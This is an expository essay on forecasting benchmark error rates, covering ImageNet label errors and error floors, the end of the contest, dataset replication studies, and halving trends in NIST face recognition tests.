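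Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a trained network to flag 5,440 pictures for which it strongly predicted a category other than the labelled one. Five online workers then judged whether each picture showed the original category, the network's category, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers chose the original category alone, which happened for 2,916 pictures. In 597 of these, most workers saw both things, so the original label was incomplete rather than wrong. Leaving those out lowers the estimated share of wrong labels from 5.8% to 4.6%. Nobody checked the pictures that the network didn't flag, so any wrong labels among them aren't counted.

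Beyer and colleagues collected label suggestions from several programs and kept the original label wherever all the programs agreed with it. They showed each of the remaining 24,889 pictures to five people, with up to eight possible labels at a time. They found no acceptable label for 3,163 pictures. On the rest, the original label matched one of the new ones 90.02% of the time.

Volkov and colleagues went through all 50,000 pictures again with seven annotators they had trained. The annotators worked on related categories together, revised unclear definitions and drew a box around each object that a viewer would notice at once. A third of the pictures had more than one valid label, and 3.8% showed nothing from the 1,000 categories. An earlier relabelling of 625 categories, described in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), had put that last share at about 5%.

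| Study | Pictures that people checked | Share of labels judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Russakovsky and colleagues | 1,500 test images | 0.3% |
| Northcutt and colleagues | 5,440 flagged validation images | 5.8% |
| Beyer and colleagues | 24,889 disputed validation images | 15.7% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 validation images | 12% |

The last three shares are percentages of all 50,000 validation images, and the 15.7% includes the pictures left without a label.

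The gap between the first row and the others is too large to be due to chance. At a rate of 5.8%, the organisers would have found about 87 wrong labels in their sample, but they found 5. They probably accepted labels that later annotators, who were shown alternatives, rejected.

The later studies don't agree closely with each other either, so no relabelling is a perfect answer key. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared the two full relabellings and found that they agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of the pictures. Volkov and colleagues also describe a test on difficult pictures in which GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, disagreed with their annotators, who adopted the model's answer about half the time.

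The 2017 winner had a top-5 error of 2.251%, so none of the three higher figures can be the lowest possible top-5 error. They are more relevant to top-1 error, but programs can get below them there too.

### Scoring below the floor

The floor applies to a system that gives correct answers. A program can get below the floor by learning which labels the labellers tended to choose, since the training labels come from the same process. Beyer and colleagues calculated that picking a valid label at random would score 29.9% on pictures labelled "desktop computer", which usually also show a monitor and a keyboard. NoisyStudent, the 2019 record holder, scored 71.1%. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues also found in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) that the labelling process introduced biases that the best programs exploit.

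Volkov and colleagues' results for EVA-02, a classifier published in 2024, can be used to count roughly how many of the original labels are wrong. They left out the pictures with no valid category, which leaves 48,114. The original label is wrong on 4,150 of these, so a program that always named something in the picture would have a top-1 error of at least 8.6%.

EVA-02's error was 8.67%, or about 4,170 misses. About 1,390 of those were on correctly labelled pictures, where it named something that wasn't there, so at most 2,780 were on wrongly labelled ones. On the other 1,370 or so wrongly labelled pictures, a third of the total, it must have given the same wrong answer as the original label. Some of these may be mistakes in the relabelling, but there are too many for the floor to be a strict limit. The measured error can keep falling below it, although the extra gains come from reproducing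 wrong labels.

### Human performance as a guide

In early 2015, the best evidence of how low the error could go was the human test by Russakovsky and colleagues. One annotator practised on 500 validation images, then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute, with an error of 5.1%. His screen listed the 1,000 categories with 13 sample pictures for each. Google's 2014 program had an error of 6.8% on the same 1,500 images.

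Most of his 76 or so mistakes came from a lack of knowledge. He confused similar breeds or species in 28 pictures, and in 18 he didn't know the right category was on the list. Another 12 pictures showed several objects, and about 5 had wrong labels.

The 5.1% error rate came from one person after moderate practice, and more practice would probably have lowered it. A second annotator, who practised on only 100 images, had an error of 12.0%. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people who tried the task without training had a median error of 19%. The 2015 winner's error was 3.567%, well below 5.1%.

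The 30 pictures (2.0%) that both the person and the program got wrong are more useful for estimating the floor. If either one could find the expected label, the picture was usually answerable, so the top-5 floor was probably no higher than about 2%. A forecaster in early 2015 could therefore accept 3.3% as possible for that year's contest, but the next halving, to 1.7%, was less certain. If only the 0.3% of plainly wrong labels set the floor, there was room for about four halvings from 6.66%.

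Shankar and colleagues later ran a more demanding human test. Five of the researchers trained on 3,000 pictures, wrote a 400-page labelling guide and consulted a dog-show judge. They then labelled 1,000 validation images, with one guess per image and credit for any correct label. Their error rates ranged from 2.7% to 8.1%, while the best program they tested had an error rate of 4.5%. The best person's error rate was below 1% on the 590 categories of inanimate objects.

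By 2022 programs had overtaken the best person on this measure too. Vasudevan and colleagues scored a program called Greedy Soups on the same 1,000 pictures, using updated labels. Its error was 1.4%, compared with 2.6% for the best person, though the person was still slightly ahead on inanimate objects.

To see how much programs could still improve, Vasudevan and colleagues also examined 676 apparent mistakes by another program, ViT-3B, on a set of 20,000 pictures that already allowed several labels. Five reviewers researched and discussed them, and concluded that 298 were correct answers, unclear cases or labeling errors. Of the remaining 378, about 40% were mistakes that a person who knew the categories would find obvious.

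Greedy Soups had an ordinary top-1 error of 9.1%, but only 1.4% after the same kind of review. The two figures come from different numbers of pictures, but they suggest that the labels cause roughly five-sixths of its measured top-1 error. It still made obvious mistakes on about 0.5% of the pictures.

### A trend with a floor

A forecaster can add a floor to the constant-ratio trend by applying the ratio only to the part of the error above it:

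error = floor + (start − floor) × ratio^years.

The error's excess over the floor shrinks by the same fraction every year. If the floor is zero, the error itself declines exponentially. If the floor is above zero, the error falls quickly at first and then levels off near the floor.

If the forecaster also treats the starting error as unknown, the formula has three unknowns, which can be solved for using three consecutive results. The resulting floor is unreliable because small differences between yearly changes affect it greatly. The results for 2013 to 2015 give an impossible floor of −1.25%. Those for 2014 to 2016 give 2.86%, but the 2017 winner's error was well below that. It is safer to estimate the floor by inspecting the labels.

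The formula can still test whether a floor on the error caused the slower progress after 2015. The error fell from 3.567% in 2015 to 2.991% in 2016. If that fall halved the excess over the floor, the floor would be 2 × 2.991 − 3.567, or about 2.4%. Another halving would have brought the error to 2.7% in 2017, but the actual result was 2.251%, below the supposed floor. This rules out an exact yearly halving towards a fixed floor.

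Other constant ratios don't fit exactly either. With a fixed floor and a constant ratio, the error has to fall by fewer percentage points each year, but it fell by 0.58 points in 2016 and 0.74 in 2017.

But real progress varies from year to year, so a fairer test compares average rates. For each of several possible floors, the table shows the average yearly ratio of the excess over that floor, before and after 2015. If a floor alone explained the slowdown, the two ratios would be equal. The last column continues the 2015–2017 rate for two more years.

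| Floor | Ratio, 2012–2015 | Ratio, 2015–2017 | Forecast for 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.79 | 1.4% |
| 0.33% | 0.59 | 0.77 | 1.5% |
| 1.0% | 0.55 | 0.70 | 1.6% |
| 1.3% | 0.53 | 0.65 | 1.7% |
| 1.8% | 0.49 | 0.51 | 1.9% |

A floor of 1.8% makes the two rates nearly equal, and both are close to a halving. The contest results alone can't rule out this version of the halving rule, in which the error above the floor halves on average but not in every year. This version would have been hard to use in advance, because the 1.8% comes from the results it is meant to explain.

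A later result makes a floor that high unlikely. In 2019 NoisyStudent had a top-5 error of 1.3% on the validation images. It had trained on outside images, which can make up for a shortage of training data but can't correct wrong labels in the test. Wrong labels should therefore have kept its error above the floor too, unless the test labels are noticeably worse than the validation labels or NoisyStudent had learned to reproduce the labellers' mistakes.

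With a floor of 1.3%, the excess ratio still rises from 0.53 to 0.65, so the floor explains only part of the slowdown. With the organisers' floor of 0.33%, it explains almost none of it. The evidence fits a low floor and slower improvement better than a high floor and steady halving. Improvement could have slowed because one-off gains ran out, because the set of training images was fixed, or because two years happened to be slow.

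### Scores after the contest ended

Since 2017 researchers have reported results on the public validation images. These scores are less reliable than contest results because anyone can compare many versions of a program on the same known labels. Most of the record-setting programs were also trained on outside images, so their results aren't directly comparable with the contest results.

NoisyStudent's top-5 error of 1.3% is fairly close to the trend, since a fall of 30% a year from 2.251% in 2017 gives 1.1% in 2019. The same trend would have reached 0.26% by 2023, less than the share of labels found wrong in the organisers' own lenient check, and about 0.09% by 2026. The later studies of leading programs give only top-1 scores, so the comparison after 2019 has to use those.

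| Year | Program | Top-1 error | Forecast at 16% a year | Forecast at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | ResNeXt-101, trained on Instagram images | 14.6% | – | – |
| 2019 | NoisyStudent | 11.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| 2022 | CoCa | 9.0% | 7.2% | 3.5% |

The 2018 and 2019 scores come from Beyer and colleagues, and the 2022 score comes from Vasudevan and colleagues. The 16% column is the fairer comparison, because top-1 error has fallen about half as fast as top-5 error on a log scale. NoisyStudent was ahead of that trend, but the error fell by only about 8% a year between NoisyStudent and CoCa, which left CoCa behind it.

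These figures don't show whether EVA-02 improved on CoCa, because EVA-02's 8.67% leaves out the 1,886 pictures with no valid category. Its error on all 50,000 is between 8.3% and 12.1%, depending on how many of those it would have missed. If the error falls 16% a year, the forecast for 2026 is 3.5%, far below either score.

CoCa's error was also nearly twice the 5% that Thompson and colleagues expected to cost around $100 billion to reach. Their projection used a power law with no minimum error, so it may understate the difficulty. If 12% of the labels are wrong, a program with an error of 5% has to repeat the wrong label on at least 58% of the mislabelled pictures, so much of the extra money would go towards reproducing labelling mistakes.

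### Signs that the floor is near

One sign that the error is near the limit of the test is that many different classifiers fail on the same pictures. Guo ran 66 classifiers trained with ImageNet labels and found 1,892 validation images, or 3.8%, that all of them got wrong. Guo could judge 1,833 of these using the labels from Volkov and colleagues.

Of the pictures that every program got wrong when scored against the original labels, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all the pictures. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects from the test's list of categories. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object.

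When many programs miss the same picture, that is only weak evidence of a wrong label unless someone inspects the picture, because many programs also fail on difficult pictures. Guo found that only 28% of the pictures one ordinary network missed had wrong labels. A forecaster can check the labels with little work by taking a few hundred pictures that all the leading programs miss and having people judge them without knowing which answer is official.

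Another sign is that gains on the original labels carry over less to corrected labels among stronger programs. In tests by Beyer and colleagues, an extra point of accuracy on the original labels went with 0.86 points on the corrected ones among the weaker half of the programs, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. The program NoisyStudent led another, BiT-L, by 0.83 points on the original labels but by 0.01 on the corrected ones.

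Relabelling can also change how programs rank against each other. Volkov and colleagues found that DINOv3 was 0.67 points ahead of SigLIP2 on the original labels but 0.74 points behind it on the new ones. EVA-02 ranked first on both sets of labels. In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues corrected the whole validation set and found no change in the ranking. On the mislabelled pictures alone, however, larger networks matched the original labels more often than smaller networks did, and the corrected labels less often. They calculated that the smaller ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if mislabelled pictures became 6% more common.

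Shrinking gaps between the leaders are easier to notice but also easier to misread. The contest winner beat the runner-up by 660 photographs in 100,000 in 2014, but by only 14 in 2015 and 40 in 2016. This could have looked like saturation, where the best systems score so near the limit that the test no longer separates them. But in 2017 the error fell by another quarter and the margin grew to 230. The teams were probably close in 2015 and 2016 because they used similar methods.

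By 2022, the case for saturation was stronger. Vasudevan and colleagues list four leading programs with top-1 accuracies of 90.5%, 90.7%, 90.9% and 91.0%. The highest and lowest differ by 250 pictures out of 50,000, and thousands of those pictures have wrong labels.

They also built a smaller test from 68 pictures on which at least three of four chosen programs had made obvious mistakes. CoCa got 42 right and Greedy Soups only 19, although their ordinary scores differ by 0.1 points. The comparison is unfair to Greedy Soups because it was one of the four programs used to choose the pictures. ViT-3B, another of the four, scored zero by design.

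## Checking that the contest will still measure the same thing

Any forecast of a contest result assumes that the contest will take place and that its task will stay the same. The last ImageNet contest took place in July 2017, so there was no official result against which to score a forecast for 2018. A forecaster who wants to predict how good image recognition will be, and not just the winning score, must also assume that a lower error rate means better recognition.

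### The end of the contest

The news that the ImageNet contest was ending was public by late March 2017, when Jack Clark wrote in *Issue 35* (2017) of his AI newsletter, Import AI, that it was sad to lose such a simple and handy measure of progress. On its page for that summer's workshop, ImageNet (2017) describes that year's contest as the last. A forecaster predicting the 2018 result could have taken this into account in spring 2017, but not in 2015.

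Li and Deng, two of ImageNet's founders, explained the decision in their talk at the workshop, *Where have we been?* (2017). They were handing the contest to Kaggle, a data-science competition website with more than a million members, because "democratizing data is vital to democratizing AI". They did not give low error rates as a reason, but Clark (2017) did in *Issue 43*. He thought programs had exhausted much of what was interesting in the test and might be starting to overfit, which means fitting the particular photographs instead of learning to recognise objects.

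Clark was an outsider, but his reading fits what Li and Deng wanted to work on next. One of their slides shows a man weighing himself while someone behind him secretly steps on the scale and others laugh. A program could correctly identify the people and the scale without understanding why the others are laughing.

Li and Deng listed three challenges that would continue on Kaggle, none of which was for naming alone: localization, detection, and detection in video. The organisers kept their evaluation server open, so researchers could still get a naming score on the contest's images. But in October 2019 ImageNet announced that it had updated the test set, and it didn't describe the changes. Later scores may therefore not be comparable with the 2017 winner's 2.251%.

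The halving rule's forecast for 2018 was 1.13%, and continuing the average rate of progress gave 1.6%. The contest can't show which was closer.

### Writing a question that can be scored

A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by writing down, before the contest, exactly what will count as the result. For 2018 the question might have read: "What is the lowest top-5 error on the 2012 test images that the organisers will list, on their results page for the 2018 round, for an entry trained only on the provided data? The question is void if they have not published that page by 31 December 2018."

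The forecast's wording has to specify the test images. This was easy for the naming task in 2017, because the rules in ImageNet (2017) stated that its data would remain unchanged from 2012. They also announced new test images for detection, so a detection forecast had to specify which set it covered.

A track's name doesn't fully specify the rule on outside data. In 2017 the "provided data" track allowed images and annotations from any of that year's tasks, so an entry in the naming task could also train on the detection images. It is safer to copy the rule into the forecast question and say what happens if the organisers change it.

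The cancellation clause can change the forecast a lot. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the contest will take place and, if it does, a 60% chance that the best error will be below 1.8%. The forecast should be 60% if cancellation voids the question, but 42% (0.7 × 0.6) if cancellation counts as a failure to get below 1.8%. A third option is to name a substitute, such as the lowest published error on the validation images, but then the forecaster is partly predicting a different series.

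Voiding questions also biases a forecaster's record if organisers tend to stop contests once scores approach their limit. The voided questions will then be mostly those on which a steady trend would have failed, so a forecaster who scores only the remaining questions will think trends are more reliable than they are.

Cancellations can also come late. On 15 June 2017, two weeks before entries closed, the organisers dropped a planned trial challenge on photographs of Amazon's storage bins because of problems with releasing the data.

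### Reusing the same test images

Scores can also become misleading even when the contest runs as planned. Baidu's repeated submissions risked adaptive overfitting, which means making design choices that help only on the test images. Because each team builds on the designs that scored best in earlier papers, a whole field can overfit in the same way, though more slowly and without anyone breaking a rule.

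The risk that programs have been tuned to particular images should be greater for the validation images than for the contest's hidden test, since anyone can score a program on the validation images as often as they like. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) therefore built a new version of the validation set and used it to test existing programs, which no one could have tuned to the new images.

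They copied the original procedure as closely as they could. They searched Flickr, which had supplied many of ImageNet's pictures, and used only photographs uploaded at about the same time as the originals. They then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to look at grids of 48 pictures and select every one that showed a given category. At least ten workers saw each grid, which also contained some of the original validation images.

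This gave every picture a selection frequency, the share of workers who accepted it. For each category, Recht and colleagues chose ten new pictures whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals. They removed mislabelled pictures by hand and ended up with 10,000 pictures.

Every program did worse on the new images. Top-1 accuracy typically fell by 11 to 14 percentage points.

| Network | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, new images | Rank, original | Rank, new |
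|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The ranking barely changed, and a straight line described the relation between the two scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2.

The slope of 1.11 means that a gain of 10 points on the original images went with a gain of about 11 on the new ones. Recht and colleagues took this as a sign that progress had been real.

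On the log scale used for the halving rule, though, progress looks slower on the new images. From AlexNet to PNASNet, top-1 error fell from 43.5% to 17.1% on the original images, a factor of 2.5, and from 56.0% to 27.8% on the new ones, a factor of 2.0. At those rates, the error takes about a third longer to halve on the new images. The fall in percentage points was similar on both sets, but it was a smaller share of the error on the new images because their error rates were higher to begin with.

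Extending the line to much lower error rates is risky because Recht and colleagues tested no program with an error below 17% on the original images. The extended line gives a program with no errors on the original images an error of 9.2% on the new ones, as if the new test had a high error floor. Recht and colleagues also got a better fit with a curve on which a perfect score on one set corresponds to a perfect score on the other.

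"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" tested existing networks on new images and compared the drop in accuracy to about five years of progress. The best network, from 2018, fell from 96% to 90% top-5 accuracy, which lies between the winning scores of 2013 and 2014. This comparison exaggerates the loss because it sets a single network against contest entries that often combined several networks. Even on the original images, the 2018 network's 4% error would have lost to Microsoft's 3.567% in 2015. Placing both of its scores on the curve of winning contest results gives a loss of about a year and a half of progress.

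### Why the scores dropped

Random variation in which photographs were chosen can't explain the drop. With 10,000 images, that variation would change a score by at most about 1 point in 95% of cases.

Adaptive overfitting doesn't fit the pattern either. The later networks came after more years of tuning on the original images, so they should have lost the most accuracy on new ones, but they lost slightly less than the earlier networks. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the test images could have added the same number of points to every network's drop, which their experiment couldn't detect. They suggest that reuse did so little harm because researchers may use the test in ways too restricted to learn much from it, and because the networks may be too similar to overfit in many different ways.

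Their preferred explanation was that the new pictures were slightly harder. To test this, they built two more sets from the same pool of Flickr pictures, using different selection rules.

| How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy | Change in top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 73% | −11.8 points | −8.2 points |
| At least 70% for every picture | 85% | −3.2 points | −1.2 points |
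| Highest in each category | 93% | +2.1 points | +1.8 points |

Accuracy varied by 14 points across three sets of correctly labeled pictures, depending only on how readily workers had accepted them. That is about as large as the gap between the worst and best of the tested networks that came after AlexNet.

A simple model shows how harder pictures can lower every score without changing the order. Recht and colleagues offer it only as an illustration. Each picture has a difficulty, and the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². A program with skill *s* has a higher chance of naming a picture correctly the further its skill exceeds the difficulty. Its accuracy on the whole set is then

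accuracy = Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Raising μ lowers the accuracy of every program, but the one with the highest *s* stays in front.

The matched set was harder even though its pictures had about the same selection frequency as the originals. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the added difficulty to the matching. Ten votes give only a rough measure of how clear a picture is. Some unclear Flickr pictures will get nine votes out of ten by luck, and the pool contained many unclear pictures. ImageNet's pictures had already passed an earlier vote, so a high score was less likely to be luck. Matching the two groups on noisy votes therefore pairs clear original pictures with new ones that are, on average, a little less clear.

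Engstrom and colleagues tested this by collecting about 40 new votes per picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Two simpler corrections left 4.6 and 5.7 points unexplained. The older votes also provided supporting evidence, since matching with five votes per picture instead of ten increased the drop from 12 to 14 points.

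The correction also lowers the slope from 1.13 in their data to 1.01, with an uncertainty of 0.09. Gains on the original images then carry over about one for one, so the larger gains that newer networks appeared to make on the new images may have come from the matching. There is still no sign that their gains shrink on new images. If the remaining gap is a constant 3.6 points, error on the new images falls by a factor of 2.3 from AlexNet to PNASNet, fairly close to the 2.5 on the original images.

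Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, proposed another cause. They found that about 48% of the new images have more than one valid label, compared with 16% of the originals, so programs more often lose points for naming a valid object other than the one accepted. Across the 315 programs they scored, the drop ranged from about 6 to 14 points with one accepted label, from 0 to 11 points when any valid label was accepted, and from 0 to 6 points on a measure of how well each program found all the valid labels.

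This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the labels for the two sets came from different relabelling projects. If the project for the new images accepted labels more generously, those images would have more valid labels and be easier to get right. Anzaku and colleagues also cite a human study of 1,000 images from each set, in which the share of images with several labels was only 4.4 percentage points higher in the new set.

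People do about equally well on both sets, according to *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). This suggests that some of the drop reflects a real weakness in the programs. Still, most of the drop probably comes from how researchers chose and labelled the pictures, and little from reuse. Overfitting is therefore unlikely to have caused much of the fall in contest errors, especially since the contest's test labels were secret.

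### The dispute over everyday vision

Recognizing objects in new photographs of the same kind is easy compared with recognizing them in a kitchen or on a street. The argument in the 2015 forum thread that contained the 3% forecast was mostly about the step from contest photographs to real settings like these.

The sceptic who started it expected computer vision to succeed commercially only where engineers could control the lighting, clutter and camera position. When someone offered driverless cars as a counterexample, the sceptic replied that these cars depended on laser range finders, GPS and detailed maps, and that cameras alone were far from reliable enough.

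The commenter who forecast 3% argued that the contest's methods also worked for other tasks. A program that can classify an image can also find the objects in it by searching different parts of the picture at different scales, and researchers were already using such programs to describe images in sentences. If so, the contest score measures an ability that other tasks also require.

A third participant, a mathematician who had worked on computer input devices, accepted that the score was related to real recognition but thought the relation would weaken as errors became rare. The small or half-hidden objects that programs still missed were uncommon in the contest but might be common elsewhere. In the mathematician's experience, a device could work well 99% of the time and still be almost unusable because of the other 1%.

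Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose awkward views make up 2% of contest pictures but 30% of what a household robot sees, and a program is wrong on half the awkward views and 1% of the others. The table compares two improvements.

| | Contest error | Household error |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2.0% | 15.7% |
| After halving errors on ordinary views | 1.5% | 15.4% |
| After halving errors on awkward views | 1.5% | 8.2% |

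Both improvements look the same in the contest, but only one makes the robot much better.

Researchers have since tested programs on pictures of this kind using ObjectNet, a set of images showing everyday objects in unusual positions and against unusual backgrounds. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* cites Borji, who questioned the quality of ObjectNet's labels but still found a substantial drop in accuracy after accounting for problems with the labels. Recht and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which standard networks also became much less accurate when researchers rotated the contest's own images or added noise or a snow-like pattern.

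These results support the sceptics' claim that a low contest error in 2015 did not mean everyday vision was nearly solved. They don't support the prediction that vision research would produce no big commercial successes, which a later reader of the thread thought had aged badly. Most of these tests used networks from before 2021, so they are weak evidence of how current systems handle unusual views.

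### From a contest error to recognition in general

The two sides in 2015 disagreed about what can be concluded from a score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) breaks the reasoning from a score to a broader claim into steps, using ideas that psychologists developed for judging intelligence tests and exams. Each step requires its own assumptions in addition to the score.

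Generalization means inferring the expected error on similar images from the error on the test images. This requires that the programs are independent of the test images and that the test images are a large enough random sample. Freiesleben and Zezulka consider this inference well supported for ImageNet, with some remaining concern about reuse of the test images.

Extrapolating from one image-recognition test to another fails for error rates, which change sharply between similar datasets, but works much better for rankings. In one study, 16 networks ranked in almost exactly the same order on other tasks as on ImageNet, although the researchers had retrained the networks for each task. In another study, six well-known methods that had brought gains on ImageNet brought similar gains when researchers trained them on a different dataset, ImageNot.

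Conceptualization is the step to a claim about image recognition itself, and it depends on whether the test captures what we mean by image recognition. Freiesleben and Zezulka doubt that top-5 error does. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" count as correct. The guesses "standard schnauzer", "giant schnauzer", "mailbox", "street sign" and "Irish terrier" count as an error, although they could all be sensible if the dog is sitting in a street.

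They conclude that ImageNet can show which methods are better but not how often a program will be wrong elsewhere. That seems right for methods that differ widely in accuracy, but among close competitors even the ranking can change with the task. Anzaku and colleagues pasted cut-out objects onto black backgrounds and scored 315 programs on finding all of them. VOLO-D5 came third, although 55 of the programs had beaten it on ordinary top-1 accuracy. Its top-1 accuracy was only 1.45 points below that of the new test's winner, so a modest difference between the tasks was enough to reorder them.

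### Which forecasts a trend in scores can support

A trend in contest errors most directly supports a forecast of the next contest error, provided the organisers keep the same test and rules. This forecast needs no assumption about what the score means, because even a program that exploits quirks of the test images will have a lower error in the contest.

The trend gives weaker support to a forecast about methods. If one family of programs has half the error of another, it will probably also do better on new photographs of similar objects. A lead of half a point is too small to support that prediction, as the changes in order at the top of Recht and colleagues' ranking show.

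To forecast how useful a program will be outside the contest, forecasters need measurements from the place where people will use it. A robot maker could photograph 400 objects in ordinary homes and run several older and newer programs on the photographs. At an error rate of about 20%, chance would shift each result by around 2 percentage points, so the test would be accurate enough to show whether the household error has been falling along with the contest error. If the two are closely related, as they were for Recht and colleagues' new images, the maker can convert a forecast of the contest error into a forecast for homes. The conversion becomes unreliable once the contest error is lower than that of every program the maker has tested.

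## Applying a halving rule to face recognition

The ImageNet contest provides only seven year-to-year changes. Face recognition has a longer record, because US government researchers have tested programs from companies and universities since 1993. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now runs these tests. Developers submit finished programs, and NIST runs them on photographs that the developers have never seen.

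Phillips, Givens and colleagues (2013), in *Biometric Face Recognition*, wrote that errors on high-quality frontal photographs had been "cut in half every two years". That is half as fast as the ImageNet halving rule assumes, but close to the contest's actual average halving time of 23 months.

### Two error rates

In the simplest task, called verification, a program compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. It calculates a similarity score and accepts the pair if the score reaches a threshold. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs it accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs it rejects.

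Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate, as Phillips, Grother and Micheals (2011) explain in *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition*. A program that rejected every pair would never make a false match, so neither rate means much alone. Testers therefore fix the false match rate and compare the false non-match rates. In 2002 the best program rejected 10% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of 1 in 100, according to NIST. NIST's baseline for later progress was 20%, at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. A forecaster who compared these two figures could wrongly conclude that the error rate had halved.

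In identification, a program searches for one face in a gallery of many people. Testers can count a miss whenever the right person isn't first on the program's list, which suits an investigator who will check the list by hand. They can also set a threshold so that only 1 in 1,000 searches for people outside the gallery returns anyone, and count a miss whenever the right person's score falls below it. The gallery's size also has to stay the same for results to be comparable. For the most accurate program of 2018, misses grew roughly as the 0.17th power of the number of people, so doubling the gallery raised them by about 12%.

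### The record behind the two-year claim

The table gives the false non-match rate at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. The first two figures come from *Industry faces up to NIST challenge for better biometrics* (Jackson, 2007), and the last from *Multiple-Biometric Evaluation (MBE) 2010* (Grother, Quinn and Phillips, 2011).

| Year | Error | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 79% | Portraits taken on different days |
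| 1997 | 54% | The same portraits |
| 2002 | 20% | Low-resolution visa photographs |
| 2006 | 1% | New high-resolution photographs and 3D scans |
| 2010 | 0.3% | The visa photographs used in 2002 |

From 1993 to 2010, the error fell by a factor of about 263. That is eight halvings in 17 years, or one every 2.1 years, so the claim fits the first and last results in the record well.

The record, however, joins three kinds of photograph. *FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Results* (Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues, 2007) describes how the tests changed. Researchers reconstructed the 1993 figure by later running an early method on the portraits, and the method needed someone to supply the position of the eyes. The eyes were 75 pixels apart on average in the 2002 visa photographs, and 400 pixels apart in the sharpest photographs of 2006.

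The best error rate in 2006 was 2.6% on the old visa photographs, compared with 1% on the new images. On a log scale, roughly a third of the fall from 20% to 1% therefore came with the new images. In MIT Technology Review's *Better Face-Recognition Software* (2007), Jonathon Phillips, who ran the tests, credited the gain largely to high-resolution and 3D recognition.

Switching back to the visa photographs in 2010 had the opposite effect. Campus ID News quotes Phillips giving the errors as 20% in 2002, about 1% in 2006 and 0.26% in the 2010 test. On the visa photographs alone, the error fell from 2.6% in 2006 to 0.3% in 2010, halving about every 15 months, while the quoted figures imply a halving about every two years over the same period. The mixed series therefore exaggerates progress before 2006 and understates it afterwards.

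### Halving times on unchanged photographs

The decline in error rates is much less regular when only pairs of results from the same photographs are used. The police photographs in the last three rows come from identification tests with a gallery of 1.6 million.

| Period | Test | Error | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–1997 | Portraits | 79% to 54% | 7.3 years |
| 2002–2006 | Visa photographs | 20% to 2.6% | 1.4 years |
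| 2006–2010 | Visa photographs | 2.6% to 0.3% | 1.3 years |
| 2010–2013 | Police photographs, one developer | 8.9% to 6.4% | 7.4 years |
| 2013–2018 | Police photographs, right person not first | 4.1% to 0.23% | 1.1 years |
| 2013–2018 | Police photographs, false positives fixed | 9.7% to 1.6% | 1.8 years |

Only the last row is close to two years. The long-run average hid slow and fast periods, each lasting several years. Farmer and Lafond found a milder form of this pattern in technology costs.

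There is no matching pair of experiments for 1997 to 2002. NIST reports that the best verification rate rose from 80% in 2000 to 90% in 2002, at a false match rate of 1 in 100. The error halved in those two years, but the two experiments were similar, not identical.

### Projecting the claim to 2018

The two-year claim would have failed badly at first. NIST compared the four developers that entered both the 2010 and 2013 identification tests, and found improvements of 10% to almost 30%. The error rate of the developer in the table fell from 8.9% to 6.4%, while halving every two years would have taken it to about 2.6%. This isn't quite a fair test, because the claim was about high-quality photographs and about 14% of the images in the police set came from cheap webcams.

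A forecaster who had stopped believing the claim by then would also have been wrong. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, repeated the October 2013 test exactly with programs submitted up to June 2018. Halving the error rate every two years from 4.1% gives a forecast of 0.81%. The best program put the wrong person first, or failed to find the right one, in 0.23% of searches, so the forecast was 3.5 times too high.

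The size of that failure depends on which error one counts. With false positives held constant, the same rule predicts that the error rate would fall from 9.7% to 1.9%, and it actually fell to 1.6%. Programs had improved much more at ranking the right person first than at giving that person a score high enough to act on without a human check. The two-year rule would therefore have been quite accurate for a company planning an automatic system, but far too slow for a police department with staff to review the candidates.

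Over the whole eight years, the rule did surprisingly well even on the first measure. NIST gives failure rates of 5% in 2010, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. Four halvings from 5% give 0.31%. But the 2010 figure is uncertain, because Grother and colleagues reported that the best program in that year's test ranked the right person first about 92% of the time. Four halvings from an 8% error rate give 0.5%, more than twice the actual 2018 rate.

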